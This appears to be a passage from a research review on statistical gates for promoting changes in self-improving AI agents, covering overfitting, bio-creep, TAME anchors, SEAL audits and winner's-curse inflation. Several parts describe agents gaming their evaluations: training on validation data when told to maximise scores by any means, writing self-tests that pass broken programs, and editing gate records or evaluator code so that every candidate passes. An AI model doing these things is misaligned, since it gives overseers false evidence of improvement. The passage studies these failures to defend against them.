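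Kaggle competitions offer a similar test, because their private data reveals whether public scores were inflated. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reports that a 2019 study of more than 100 competitions found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) finds that public and private scores tend to move together, although both vary considerably. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes an exception in a contest with nearly 2,000 participants, where one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score and led the public leaderboard, but finished eighth.

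Bertran and colleagues looked for the same effect in AI research agents. Agents based on Claude Opus tried to improve models on eight datasets, ranging from census records to image generation, in runs of up to several hundred attempts. After each attempt, the agents saw the model's score on a validation set, which served as the evaluation set. Scores on separate holdout data rose along with the validation scores on all eight datasets, with no sign of overfitting.

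Their explanation is that good strategies are short. An agent may see hundreds of scores, but it often ends up with a list of familiar choices, such as a type of model and a learning rate. To test this, they had a second agent compress the strategy behind each new best model into at most 32 tokens. A third agent then trained a model from that description, without access to the validation data or the original code. In 38 of 41 cases, the new model came within 5% of the original's validation score or beat it. With an empty description, the third agent did only about as well as the first agent's first attempt.

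A 32-token description can hold little information about the peculiarities of thousands of validation examples. The formal bound based on its length is still loose, because it counts every possible string of 32 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 examples, the bound allows an error of about 20 percentage points.

In another experiment, the agents learned only whether each model had beaten the best so far. On all eight datasets, they matched or slightly outperformed agents that saw full scores. This suggests that gates such as REUSE may be able to hide scores from a proposer without much loss in performance. With a limit of 50 attempts and seven improvements, Bertran and colleagues could also count the possible histories, about 14 million for the seventh improvement. On the five classification datasets, the resulting 95% margins of error were between 0.6 and 2.5 points, and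 the gaps between validation and holdout accuracy were at most 1.9 points.

These results may not carry over to gates with small evaluation sets. The validation sets for the classification tasks had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples. If an agent picks the best of 300 equally good models whose scores are independent, the winner's score will be too high by about 2.9 standard errors on average. That is one point for models with 94% accuracy on 5,000 examples, but 14 points for models with 60% accuracy on 100. Real candidates resemble each other, so the effect would be smaller in both cases, but it would still be larger with the smaller set. In the TRUST stress test described earlier, which used only 20 tasks, the measured score rose by 24 points while the true score fell.

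Agents' access to the tasks also matters. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means, in some cases with much smaller validation sets. The agents soon trained their models directly on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. When another agent tried to reproduce each model from a 128-token description, the reproduction fell more than 5% short of the original in all 38 of these cases, but in only six of the other 64. A designer could use the same check on a suspicious promotion without any new tasks.

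*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) provides a test with much less data. Coding agents searched for better ways to combine economists' forecasts of growth in the euro area, using a keep-if-better loop adapted from Karpathy's. The agents made 661 attempts across three separate searches, and every attempt was scored on the same 65 quarterly forecasts. The best methods reduced the typical forecast error by 14%, 49% and 19% compared with a simple average of the forecasts.

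Shin assembled data for the next 36 quarters only after the searches ended, and scored each winning method on it once. The first two methods still beat the simple average, by 5.5% and 19%, though neither difference was statistically significant. The third was 9% worse. Overfitting may explain the decline, but so could the pandemic, which fell in the later period, or other changes in the economy. With 2020 left out, the first two methods beat the average by 14% and 26%, but the third was 17% worse.

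## Losses and faults that a valid test lets through

A statistical test limits only the error that its null hypothesis describes. A gate can therefore stay within its error budget while the system gets worse. This can happen through a series of small losses that the gate permits, or in one step if the score does not measure what the owner cares about.

### Small losses that add up

With a noninferiority margin of one point, each candidate only has to come within one point of the incumbent it replaces. Fifty promotions in a row could therefore all count as correct and still lower the score by almost 50 points in total.

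An unlucky run of slightly harmful proposals can cause such a decline. Suppose 15% of tasks are discordant and the gate uses 9,300 fresh tasks per comparison, enough to promote 80% of changes that have no effect. The gate would also promote about a third of changes that lower the score by half a point. A hundred such proposals would lower the score by about 17 points, and none of the promotions would count as an error.

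Shrinking the margin is one remedy, but it requires a very large number of tasks. Dividing a total allowance of five points among 50 promotions leaves 0.1 points for each, and showing that a change with no effect loses less than that takes about 930,000 tasks. Comparing each candidate with the original version as well requires far fewer. If the two versions disagree on 15% of tasks, about 370 tasks are enough to show that a candidate as good as the original is less than five points worse.

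### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. Approved drugs can gradually get worse if each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last one approved. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same risk in diagnostic software, which a manufacturer can update far more often than a drug.

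They simulated software that classifies patients as ill or healthy. Its sensitivity is the share of ill patients it identifies, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it improved at least one of the two and made neither more than five points worse. The researchers compared several policies for approving updates:

- Reset compares each update with the latest approved version, at a 5% level.
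- Baseline compares it with the original version, also at a 5% level.
- BAC, short for "bad approval count", compares it with every version approved so far, and limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time points.

In one simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between the two. Each step is acceptable, but after two steps both measures are 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, proposals improved for 15 time points and then alternately declined and improved. In a third, every proposal was four points better than the latest approved version on both measures. Sensitivity and specificity were almost equal throughout, so the table gives their average in per cent:

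| Policy | Declining proposals, final score | Rising, then varying, final score | Large improvements, average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 79 | 70 | 68 |
| Reset | 72 | 80 | 77 |
| Baseline | 78 | 75 | 78 |
| BAC | 78 | 80 | 75 |

In the first simulation, Reset approved about nine updates and performance fell seven points. Baseline prevented that decline, but in the second simulation it accepted any version that compared well with the weak original. Performance there varied widely and ended about five points below the level under Reset and BAC. BAC avoided both problems but adopted large improvements more slowly.

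BAC compares an update with the approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. Each comparison can use the full significance level for that update because, to be approved, a bad update must first pass the comparison with the earliest version relative to which it is unacceptable, and the probability of that is at most the significance level.

BAC recovers each test's share of the error budget when the test leaves the 15-point window, so it does not limit errors over an unlimited run. Feng and colleagues found that controlling errors indefinitely would greatly slow the approval of good updates. They suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates in between.

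When they wrote, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only proposed a framework for such updates. In December 2024 it published final guidance on what it now calls predetermined change control plans. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the planned modifications, explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each modification, and assesses the benefits and risks. It has to state the acceptance criteria in advance. The risk assessment compares the device after each modification with the unmodified device, and also considers the combined effect of all the modifications. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new submission for each. The guidance is a set of recommendations and does not prescribe an error rate for a series of updates.

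### When one kind of task gets worse

Suppose a tenth of an agent's tasks involve databases. A new prompt lowers the agent's success rate by 30 points on those tasks and raises it by five points on all others. The overall success rate rises by 1.5 points, so promoting the prompt is correct under a gate that tests only the average, even though people who use the agent for databases are much worse off.

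Edits often break things that used to work. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) cites measurements in which edits accepted under keep-if-better broke between 2.5% and 43% of the items the incumbent had solved.

Checking each category separately requires more data. An evaluation set of 500 tasks would contain only about 50 database tasks. If the two versions get different results on 15% of those, the measured change on database tasks has a standard error of 5.5 points. Even if the two versions tie, the 95% lower bound on the change is about −9 points.

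### The four parts of TAME

TAME is a family of gates that check both the average and every category. The name stands for the four choices that define each gate: tolerance, anchor, margin and evaluation data. Let ŝ_c be a version's measured score on category *c*. The gate promotes a candidate only if

average over categories of [ŝ_c(candidate) − ŝ_c(incumbent)] ≥ τ

and, for every category,

ŝ_c(candidate) ≥ a_c − η

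The tolerance η is the loss the gate accepts in a category, so it serves as a noninferiority margin. TAME uses "margin" for τ, the minimum measured gain in the average. If τ is larger than the estimation error, every promotion raises the true average.

The anchor a_c is the level with which the gate compares the candidate's score on a category. Hamm and Zhang study three choices:

- The incumbent anchor is the current version's score.
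- The start anchor is the original version's score, which never changes.
- The record anchor is the highest score that any version had when the gate promoted it, or the original score if that is higher.

These correspond closely to the versions that Reset, Baseline and BAC use for comparison.

The gate can use fresh evaluation tasks for every decision. It can also reuse one set of tasks if the proposer receives only the gate's decisions and the gate accounts for the possible decision histories, as REUSE does.

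### Why the incumbent anchor does not limit the total loss

Suppose every measured score is within ε of the true score. With the start anchor, a promoted candidate's measured score on a category can be at most η below the original version's measured score. Measurement error in the two scores can add up to 2ε to the true loss, so the total loss on that category since the start is at most η + 2ε, however many promotions the gate makes. With the record anchor, the same argument limits the loss from the best level reached.

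The true loss can reach this bound. With a tolerance of two points and measurement errors of up to five, a category with a true score of 80% might measure 75% at the start. A candidate with a true score of 68% in that category might measure 73% and just pass. The true loss is then 12 points, or 2 + 2 × 5.

With the incumbent anchor, the same limit applies to each promotion separately, because the anchor falls whenever the score does. Only the margin limits the total loss, by capping the number of promotions. If the average starts at 40% and each promotion must raise it by one point, at most 60 promotions are possible. With a five-point tolerance, each promotion could lower the same category's score by five points, so that score could fall to zero.

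Hamm and Zhang give an example with two categories, no measurement error, a tolerance of two points and a margin of half a point. The scores start at 50% and 10%. Six proposals raise the first category to 80%. Each of the next 25 lowers the first category by 1.9 points and raises the second by 3.5, so the average rises by 0.8 points.

| Anchor | Harmful proposals promoted | First category at the end | Average at the end |
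|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 25 | 32.5% | 65.0% |
| Start | 16 | 49.6% | 57.8% |
| Record | 1 | 78.1% | 45.8% |

The incumbent anchor produces the highest average of the three here, so it is the best choice if the owner cares only about the average. In that case, a gate with no category check would do equally well.

### How the anchors performed in simulations

Hamm and Zhang simulated systems with six categories and 300 proposals per run. They used three problems, in which a system was either a set of skills that edits could switch on or off, a point in space that edits could move slightly, or a list of rules. They could set how strongly edits that helped some categories hurt others.

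With margins large enough for the guarantees to apply, none of the 608,743 promotions lowered the true average, and no category fell further than the start and record anchors allowed. But with 100 tasks per category, the margin had to be 19 points, and only one edit passed in 18,000 runs. With moderate conflict between categories, the gate with the start anchor achieved 42% of the gain possible with perfect measurement with 1,200 tasks per category, and 86% with 20,000.

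They also tested a more practical version with 100 tasks per category, a five-point tolerance and a margin of two standard errors. That margin is too small for the guarantees to hold. The table shows the results under strong conflict, with one figure each for the skill, space and rule problems. A run "lost a category" if any category was ever more than 20 points below its starting level.

| Gate | Runs that lost a category | Average gain in points |
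|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | 98%, 40%, 58% | 19, 44, 25 |
| Average only | 82%, 27%, 25% | 12, 35, 10 |
| Incumbent anchor | 58%, 20%, 24% | 8, 35, 10 |
| Start anchor | 0%, 1%, 1% | 2, 31, 5 |
| Record anchor | 0%, 0%, 0% | 2, 23, 3 |

Losses under the incumbent anchor kept accumulating. In the skill problem, 15% of runs had lost a category after 100 proposals, 40% after 200 and 58% after 300. The start and record anchors prevented nearly all such losses, but in two of the three problems they also prevented most of the improvement.

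A gate with the incumbent anchor can prevent the decline by allowing no measured loss, but then it promotes very few changes. Under moderate conflict, this strict gate gained 8, 53 and 3 points in the three problems. The gate with the start anchor and a five-point tolerance gained 46, 58 and 16 points, and it lost a category in at most about 1% of runs.

The start anchor does not protect improvements made during a run. Under moderate conflict in the skill problem, a category fell more than 20 points below its best level in 66% of runs with the start anchor, but in at most 2% with the record anchor. An owner who relies on an ability gained during a run therefore needs the record anchor.

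### Losses that disappear before the end

Hamm and Zhang also tested the gates on a real language model, the small Qwen3-4B. One copy of the model worked on six kinds of arithmetic and geometry problems, and a second copy rewrote the first copy's prompt. Each gate had 15 runs of 50 proposals. The original prompt scored 39% on average. Keep-if-better reused the same 200 tasks per category, while the other gates drew 100 fresh tasks per category for every decision.

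| Gate | Runs that lost a category at any time | At the end | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | 7 of 15 | 0 | 44 |
| Average only | 6 of 15 | 0 | 40 |
| Incumbent anchor | 0 of 15 | 0 | 34 |
| Start anchor | 0 of 15 | 0 | 37 |
| Record anchor | 0 of 15 | 0 | 34 |

Without an anchor, 13 of 30 runs lost a category at some point, and in 12 of them the category was simple geometry. In one run, the first promotion raised the average from 39% to 61% while geometry fell from 29% to 8%. Later edits repaired the damage every time, so a test of the final prompts alone would have missed all 13 losses. The faulty prompts stayed in use for 1 to 21 of the 50 decisions. These temporary losses would matter if people used each new version as soon as the gate promoted it, but not if they received only the final version.

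The start anchor gained six points less than keep-if-better, and the incumbent and record anchors each gained ten points less. Four points of each shortfall came from the stricter test of the average, which all the anchored gates shared. Runs with the incumbent anchor had only about four promotions each, too few for small losses to accumulate, so they do not show that this anchor is safe. The researchers also chose tasks on which edits often conflict. Of 100 trial edits, 66 raised the average while lowering some category by more than five points.

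In a separate test of the margin, runs started from a strong prompt that left little room for improvement. The average fell more than two points below an earlier level in seven of ten runs with no margin, but in none of the runs with a margin of one or two standard errors.

TAME protects only the categories it measures. It also cannot detect the loss of a backup safeguard. If two instructions in a prompt prevent the same mistake, deleting one may not change any score. Hamm and Zhang cite a 2026 study by So and colleagues in which gates accepted such deletions, and the damage appeared only when a different model used the prompt.

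### The two-gate rule

Cai and colleagues protect existing abilities by separating the tasks that the incumbent fails from those it already solves. Let *Z* be the incumbent's failure rate, *L* the number of points that changes on failed tasks add to the overall score, and *D* the average size of the change on solved tasks. Then

true gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)D

Because results vary between attempts, a task can count partly as failed and partly as solved.

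Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks, and a new prompt solves a quarter of those. That adds ten points to the overall score. If performance on the tasks the agent already solved changes by five points on average, the loss there is at most 0.6 × 5, or three points, so the agent gains at least seven overall. The two-gate rule sets a minimum for *L* and a maximum for *D*. It promotes the candidate only if the measured values meet both limits and the limits guarantee a gain after allowing for measurement error.

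The rule has a performance ceiling because it always sets aside enough to cover the largest loss it allows. An agent that solves 96% of its tasks can gain at most four points. With a five-point limit on changes to solved tasks, the rule sets aside 0.96 × 5, or 4.8 points, so no candidate can pass. The ceiling is about 95% even with perfect measurement. If the combined measurement errors are five points, the ceiling falls to about 90%.

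Cai and colleagues also propose setting aside only the loss that the candidate could plausibly have caused, based on its own results. If that loss is at most one point on solved tasks, the agent at 96% sets aside only 0.96 points and can still improve. The ceiling therefore comes partly from how the gate treats possible losses, not from the limits of the agent's ability.

The two-gate rule does not protect every category. An average drop of five points on solved tasks could mean that the agent now fails every task in a category that makes up 5% of them. The rule also compares each candidate with the current incumbent, so the agent could start failing another whole category at the next promotion while its overall score still rises.

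Too little data can stop progress well below the ceiling. Cai and colleagues tried a version of their approach on DS-1000, a benchmark of Python data-science problems, with 48 validation tasks for each group of candidates. In separate tests, 26% to 39% of the candidates from each of three proposal methods appeared to meet a chosen target, although these estimates were very uncertain. Only two of the 288 candidates passed validation. One rejected candidate later proved at least 5.6 points better on the separate tasks. Its gain on failed tasks had looked large enough in validation, but the lower bound on that gain was 3.8 points, below the target of five.

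### Scores that miss the goal

An error budget limits how often a test wrongly concludes that a change raised the score, but it doesn't protect against a score that measures usefulness poorly. Suppose a change raises the score by two points but makes the agent less useful. If the old and new versions get different results on 15% of tasks, a test at the 5% level will promote the change 80% of the time with 2,300 tasks and almost always with 10,000. A larger evaluation set therefore makes this mistake more likely.

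A designer can allow for the difference between the score and the goal only if they know how large it is. In TAME, if the score for each category is always within three points of what the owner wants to measure, the possible loss in that category grows by six points. If the scores come from a language-model judge whose bias nobody has measured, the guarantee no longer holds.

The problem is worse when the agent writes its own tests. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models improve programs that play Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model could rewrite the program and the tests it used to judge the program. The researchers measured real performance separately and hid the results from the model.

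In Pong, the final programs from six of the seven models scored −21, the worst possible result, but scored between 83% and 100% on the models' own tests. This can happen without deliberate cheating, because a model that misunderstands the game can make the same mistake in both the program and the test. Changing the program to pass the test then does not fix the mistake.

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any gate that uses only evidence the agent can see. The rate at which the gate rejects acceptable candidates plus the rate at which it accepts harmful ones must be at least 1 − *TV*. *TV*, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between how likely acceptable and harmful candidates are to produce the same evidence. If *TV* is 0.1, a gate that accepts only 5% of harmful candidates must reject at least 85% of acceptable ones. More careful self-assessment cannot overcome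 this limit without new information.

Their remedy, SEAL, adds a hidden audit. The system runs the candidate and incumbent on game settings that the agent cannot see or change, and tells the agent only whether it accepted the candidate. The table gives average final scores in the game Breakout over three runs, where a human reference score is 30.5:

| Model | No gate | Gate using the agent's own tests | SEAL |
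|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 30.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 35.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | timed out | 20.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 |

All six models did better with SEAL than with no gate, which would happen by chance one time in 64 if the two were equally good. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the three runs varied widely. The final programs still scored between 86% and 100% on the agents' own tests, so SEAL improved the programs without making those tests more informative.

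SEAL accepts a candidate if its audit score is no more than a set amount below the incumbent's. Losses can therefore add up as they do under Reset. SEAL also has no stated error rate, so a designer who wants one would have to replace this comparison with a statistical test.

### Protecting the gate and its records

The agent must also be unable to change the gate. An agent that can edit the list of past tests could delete its failures and start again with a full error budget, and one that can edit the evaluation code could make every candidate pass. The formulas would still be correct, but they would no longer describe what the system does. Hamm and Zhang therefore limit their guarantees to a fixed evaluator.

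Sengupta separates these parts in SEA, an architecture for self-improving agents. The underlying language model stays fixed, and the agent can change only its prompts, tools and other surrounding software, along with a small component that selects strategies. The gates and error budgets belong to a separate controller. After each round, the controller records its decision and how much of the error budget it used, so that someone can check the run later.

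SEA still lets language models write tests for use during a search. For a software bug, a model reads the bug report and writes a script that should fail until someone fixes the bug. SEA discards any script that passes on the original code. It runs the benchmark's hidden tests only on the final patch, so that they remain an unbiased measure. A patch can pass the model's scripts and still fail the hidden tests.

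### Tasks that differ from those in use

A valid test's result holds only for the mix of tasks it samples. In the earlier database example, the new prompt gained 1.5 points when database tasks made up 10% of the total. If they make up 40% of the tasks in real use, the same prompt loses nine points. The overall score on the original mix would not reveal that loss, however many tasks were tested.

The mix can also change during a run. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that online testing methods guard against bio-creep only if the data distribution stays the same. Feng and colleagues simulated a case in which the better of two versions kept changing, and BAC approved updates that looked good only temporarily. The software's final sensitivity and specificity were about 63% under BAC, compared with 77% when the original version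 was left unchanged.

If a designer can limit how much the mix of tasks will change, the gate can require a larger gain to compensate. Cai and colleagues prove a version of their guarantee that subtracts the total change in the task distribution over the run. A designer cannot tell from past results alone how large that change will be.

### Changes that alter their own test conditions

Sometimes the promotion itself changes the mix of tasks. If a new version of a coding assistant handles small fixes well, people may start giving it larger jobs. Testing both versions on the same old tasks keeps the comparison fair, but it cannot show how well the new version will do on those larger jobs.

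SEA tries to correct for this. Its gate for software changes calculates

lower bound on the gain − ε × W

and promotes the candidate if the result is no lower than a small permitted loss. *W* measures how far the candidate's distribution of scores has moved from the incumbent's, and ε is an estimate of how strongly changes to the agent affect its future tasks. If the lower bound is three points, *W* is five points and ε is 0.4, the corrected gain is one point.

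The correction penalizes larger improvements more, because *W* is always at least as large as the measured difference between the average scores. If ε is 1 or more, the penalty cancels the whole measured gain, and a candidate can pass only by using the permitted loss. If ε is too small, the gate may miss real harm. Sengupta acknowledges that the method depends on knowing a limit for ε. Permitted losses can again accumulate, because each candidate is compared with the current version.

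SEA checks separately for forgotten abilities by comparing performance on a set of past tasks with the best earlier result on each. This resembles TAME's record anchor, but SEA averages the losses. If the agent loses all ability on one of ten tasks and keeps the rest, the average loss is only ten points.

SEA combines several methods that have their own proofs, but those proofs assume that the agent does not influence its data or how others evaluate it. Sengupta describes whether the combination is safe when the agent does both as an open question. In live tests on 52 software problems, SEA's other components raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another, each in a single run. These tests do not answer the safety question because they left out the gate for software changes.

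## Do statistical gates make whole runs better?

A gate with a small error budget makes few false promotions, but it does not necessarily produce a better system. A gate that rejects every candidate makes no false promotions and never improves the system. Keep-if-better can promote many useless changes and still end up with a better system if it also promotes the good ones. In the Covertype experiment described earlier, about a fifth of keep-if-better's promotions were false, yet its final accuracy matched that of REUSE, which made no false promotions.

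### The winner's curse

Hu and Tang calculate how much the winner's curse inflates the top candidate's score in a round. In their model, the true gains of the *K* candidates vary around an average μ with standard deviation *s*. Each measured gain is the true gain plus an error. Part of the error is the same for every candidate, because all of them are compared with the same incumbent on the same tasks. The rest varies between candidates with standard deviation *e*.

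The measured gains in a round therefore have a standard deviation of σ = √(*s*² + *e*²). On average, the highest of *K* normally distributed values lies κ standard deviations above the mean, where κ is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. Only a share *s*²/σ² of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real, so the average overstatement is

(1 − s²/σ²) × σ × κ

Suppose the average proposal lowers performance by two points and true gains have a standard deviation of three points. Suppose also that the noise has a standard deviation of four points, which is about right for a comparison on 94 tasks when 15% are discordant. Then the measured gains have a standard deviation σ of 5 points, and the real share of their variance is 9/25, or 36%. On average, the best of four candidates appears to beat the incumbent by −2 + 5.15, or about 3.2 points, but its true gain is −2 + 1.85,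 or about −0.2 points.

Looking only at promoted candidates makes the overstatement larger. If a single candidate is truly four points worse than the incumbent and the noise is four points, it scores higher 16% of the time. When it does, its measured gain averages 2.1 points, which is 6.1 points too high.

To check the statistical model, Hu and Tang had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions and scored every candidate on both the evaluation tasks and 600 held-out tasks. With 16 evaluation tasks, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead over the other candidates was real, depending on the setting. Given the noise and spread in the same data, the statistical model predicted this share with an average error of about six percentage points.

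### The threshold with the highest expected gain

The same model gives the best threshold for a single decision. Assume that the errors are independent and that the designer knows μ, *s* and *e*. A measured gain *x* then implies an expected true gain of

μ + h²(x − μ), where h² = s²/(s² + e²)

This estimate pulls the measured gain towards the average proposal, and it pulls harder when the noise is large. Rejecting a candidate gains nothing, so the gate should promote whenever the estimate is above zero. Solving for *x* gives the threshold

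τ* = μ − μ/h² = −μe²/s²

In the example, τ* is 2 × 16/9, or about 3.6 points. A 5% test requires 1.64 standard errors, or about 6.6 points. The table shows what each rule would do with single proposals of this kind:

| Rule | Required measured gain | Proposals promoted | False share of promotions | Average gain per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | above 0 | 34% | 52% | −0.03 |
| Best threshold | 3.6 | 13% | 36% | +0.12 |
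| 5% test | 6.6 | 4% | 23% | +0.08 |

The 5% test has the smallest share of false promotions, but the lower threshold produces 50% more gain. A candidate exactly at τ* has an even chance of being harmful, so a gate that maximizes expected gain has to accept many false promotions.

When scores are noisy, keep-if-better is the best rule only if the average proposal has no effect, which makes the threshold τ* zero. If the average proposal helps, the threshold is negative, and the gate should promote some candidates that score slightly lower than the incumbent. If most proposals do harm and differ little from each other, the threshold can be far above the threshold of a 5% test. Reducing *s* from three points to one raises it to 32 points. Adding tasks shrinks *e*² and moves the threshold towards zero, so keep-if-better comes closer to the best rule.

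The best threshold can also change during a run. In Hu and Tang's pilot runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one task, the first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt gained an average of 5.6 points (standard deviation 8.6), while later rewrites lost an average of 9.4 points (standard deviation 7.1). With 16 tasks and 15% discordance, the best threshold would be about −7 points for the first rewrite and +17 points for later ones. A 5% test would set the threshold at about 16 points throughout, which would be far too strict at first and slightly too lenient afterwards.

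A simple threshold is not enough when candidates share an error. If all four candidates beat the incumbent by a similar amount, the incumbent may have been unlucky on those tasks, so the calculation also uses the round's average score. The rule ignores how a promotion affects later proposals, so it may not be the best one for a whole run.

### A preregistered test on whole runs

Hu and Tang compared gates across 288 self-improvement runs, after fixing their hypotheses and design in a dated plan. In each of 20 rounds, a Qwen2.5 model wrote four new versions of its own prompt after seeing four of its mistakes. Those mistakes came from a pool separate from the evaluation set, so the size of that set affected only the gate. Each run used the same evaluation set throughout, and Hu and Tang measured true performance on another 600 tasks.

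The study had four settings. A 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model each sorted questions into the 50 categories of the TREC dataset. The smaller model also sorted bank customers' messages into the 77 categories of Banking77 and solved the mathematics problems of GSM8K. Each setting had eight seeds for each combination of gate and evaluation set. Besides keep-if-better, the gates were:

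- a sign test of the best candidate at the 5% level
- select-then-confirm, which picks the best candidate on half of the tasks and promotes it if it also beats the incumbent on the other half
- a calibrated gate, which uses the expected true gain described above, with μ and *s* taken from pilot runs, and also requires a positive measured gain.

The table combines the four settings. A promotion counts as harmful if the score on the 600 held-out tasks fell. The last column is the average held-out gain in percentage points.

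| Evaluation tasks | Gate | Promotions in 32 runs | Harmful | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Keep-if-better | 69 | 19 | 7.2 |
| 16 | 5% sign test | 3 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 16 | Select-then-confirm | 31 | 5 | 5.6 |
| 16 | Calibrated gate | 50 | 15 | 5.0 |
| 64 | Keep-if-better | 111 | 34 | 9.3 |
| 64 | 5% sign test | 28 | 5 | 7.7 |
| 64 | Select-then-confirm | 60 | 16 | 8.6 |
| 64 | Calibrated gate | 82 | 25 | 8.1 |
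| 256 | Keep-if-better | 150 | 49 | 11.8 |

Keep-if-better had the highest average gain at both sizes where the study compared gates. With 16 tasks, the sign test resulted in no harmful promotions but lost most of the improvement. A candidate needed at least five wins and no losses to pass, a lead of at least 31 percentage points.

The planned comparisons used the runs with 16 tasks. The calibrated gate finished 2.1 points behind keep-if-better, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 points behind to 0.1 ahead. Select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points behind, with a standard error of 1.2. Neither overall difference was statistically significant, but the first interval suggests that the calibrated gate probably has little or no average benefit in these settings. The calibrated gate did worst on GSM8K, where its pilot estimates came from a single run.

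A larger evaluation set helped on only one of the three benchmarks. Increasing the set from 16 to 256 tasks raised the gain on TREC from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K the increase was 1.6 points, well within the noise, and on Banking77 no gate raised average performance by more than half a point.

Evaluation-set size had a much clearer effect on how much the final score overstated accuracy. With 16 tasks, the final prompt scored 13 to 20 points higher on the evaluation set than on held-out data, depending on the setting. With 256 tasks, the difference was one to five points. In further runs with a 14-billion-parameter proposer, the smaller model gained 26 to 33 points on TREC, and the evaluation score was again more accurate with more tasks.

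### A degradation that did not recur

Banking77 also tested whether keep-if-better damages an agent with little room to improve. With 16 tasks, the agent's score on the evaluation set rose by 12.5 points, while its held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7. Four of the eight runs ended below the starting prompt. An earlier exploratory study with three seeds found an average loss of 5.4 points.

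In the PACE experiments, ZayxShawn reported the clearest damage in the smallest model, which had half a billion parameters. Hu and Tang tested no model that small, so their result does not rule out harm to weaker agents. But it shows that many false promotions don't always add up to a large loss.

### Lock-in

Hu and Tang suggest that reusing the same tasks can make keep-if-better stricter than it looks, an effect they call lock-in. Suppose the incumbent's true accuracy is 60%, but it scored 70% on the evaluation set, partly by luck. A candidate with a true accuracy of 65% would be rejected if it scored 65%, even though it is better. The incumbent's inflated score acts as an unintended threshold ten points above its true accuracy.

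The preregistered runs fit this explanation. With 16 tasks, the incumbent's score was inflated by an average of 13.6 points in the second half of a run, not counting any inflation in the starting prompt's score. When a candidate replaced an incumbent that had itself won on those tasks, the measured gain was 5.2 points too high, compared with the 9.7 points the model predicts for fresh tasks. In exploratory runs with larger evaluation sets, the share of candidates that scored above the incumbent fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in the last ten.

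Good proposals also became rarer, which could explain much of that last decline. The share of candidates with a held-out gain above 1.8 points fell from 32% to 2.3%. Another 14% of late candidates had positive gains too small to distinguish from zero, so it is unclear how much improvement was missed because of lock-in.

In one small experiment, Hu and Tang drew a fresh set of 64 tasks in every round. Keep-if-better then promoted 33 changes instead of 16 across three runs, but gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Lock-in would produce this pattern when most proposals are harmful, but three runs in one setting cannot establish the cause.

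Replaying single decisions supports the same idea. With 16 fresh tasks for each decision, keep-if-better lost an average of 0.47 points per decision, while the calibrated gate gained 0.28 and a 5% sign test gained 0.06. With 128 fresh tasks, the calibrated gate gained 0.66 points, keep-if-better 0.50 and the sign test 0.49. The calibrated gate therefore helped with isolated decisions on fresh tasks, but that advantage disappeared in whole runs on reused tasks.

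### Scores that prompt optimizers report

Hu and Tang found similar overstatement in two widely used prompt optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2. GEPA has a language model analyze a program's failures and rewrite its instructions, then returns the version that scores best on a validation set. MIPROv2 writes a fixed list of instructions and searches among them. Qwen3.5-4B performed the tasks, and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the instructions.

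The table compares the gain on the validation set with the gain on 600 held-out tasks, in percentage points and averaged over five seeds:

| Optimizer and task | 16 validation tasks: measured | Held-out | 256 validation tasks: measured | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
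| GEPA from a strong prompt, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA from a strong prompt, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

When GEPA started from a strong prompt and used 16 validation tasks, it appeared to gain 25 points, but the real gains were two and four points. The original GEPA paper reports results on separate test sets, so this result does not mean that its published gains are inflated.

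More validation tasks made GEPA's scores more accurate but didn't make its programs better. Each run from the simple prompt had a budget of 1,000 evaluations, so a run with 256 validation tasks could examine only about three programs. At 2,250 evaluations, it had found nine programs and a run with 16 tasks had found 91, but their held-out gains were still similar. MIPROv2 tried about the same instructions with either validation set, so the larger set required 16 times as many evaluations, but it nearly doubled the real gain on TREC.

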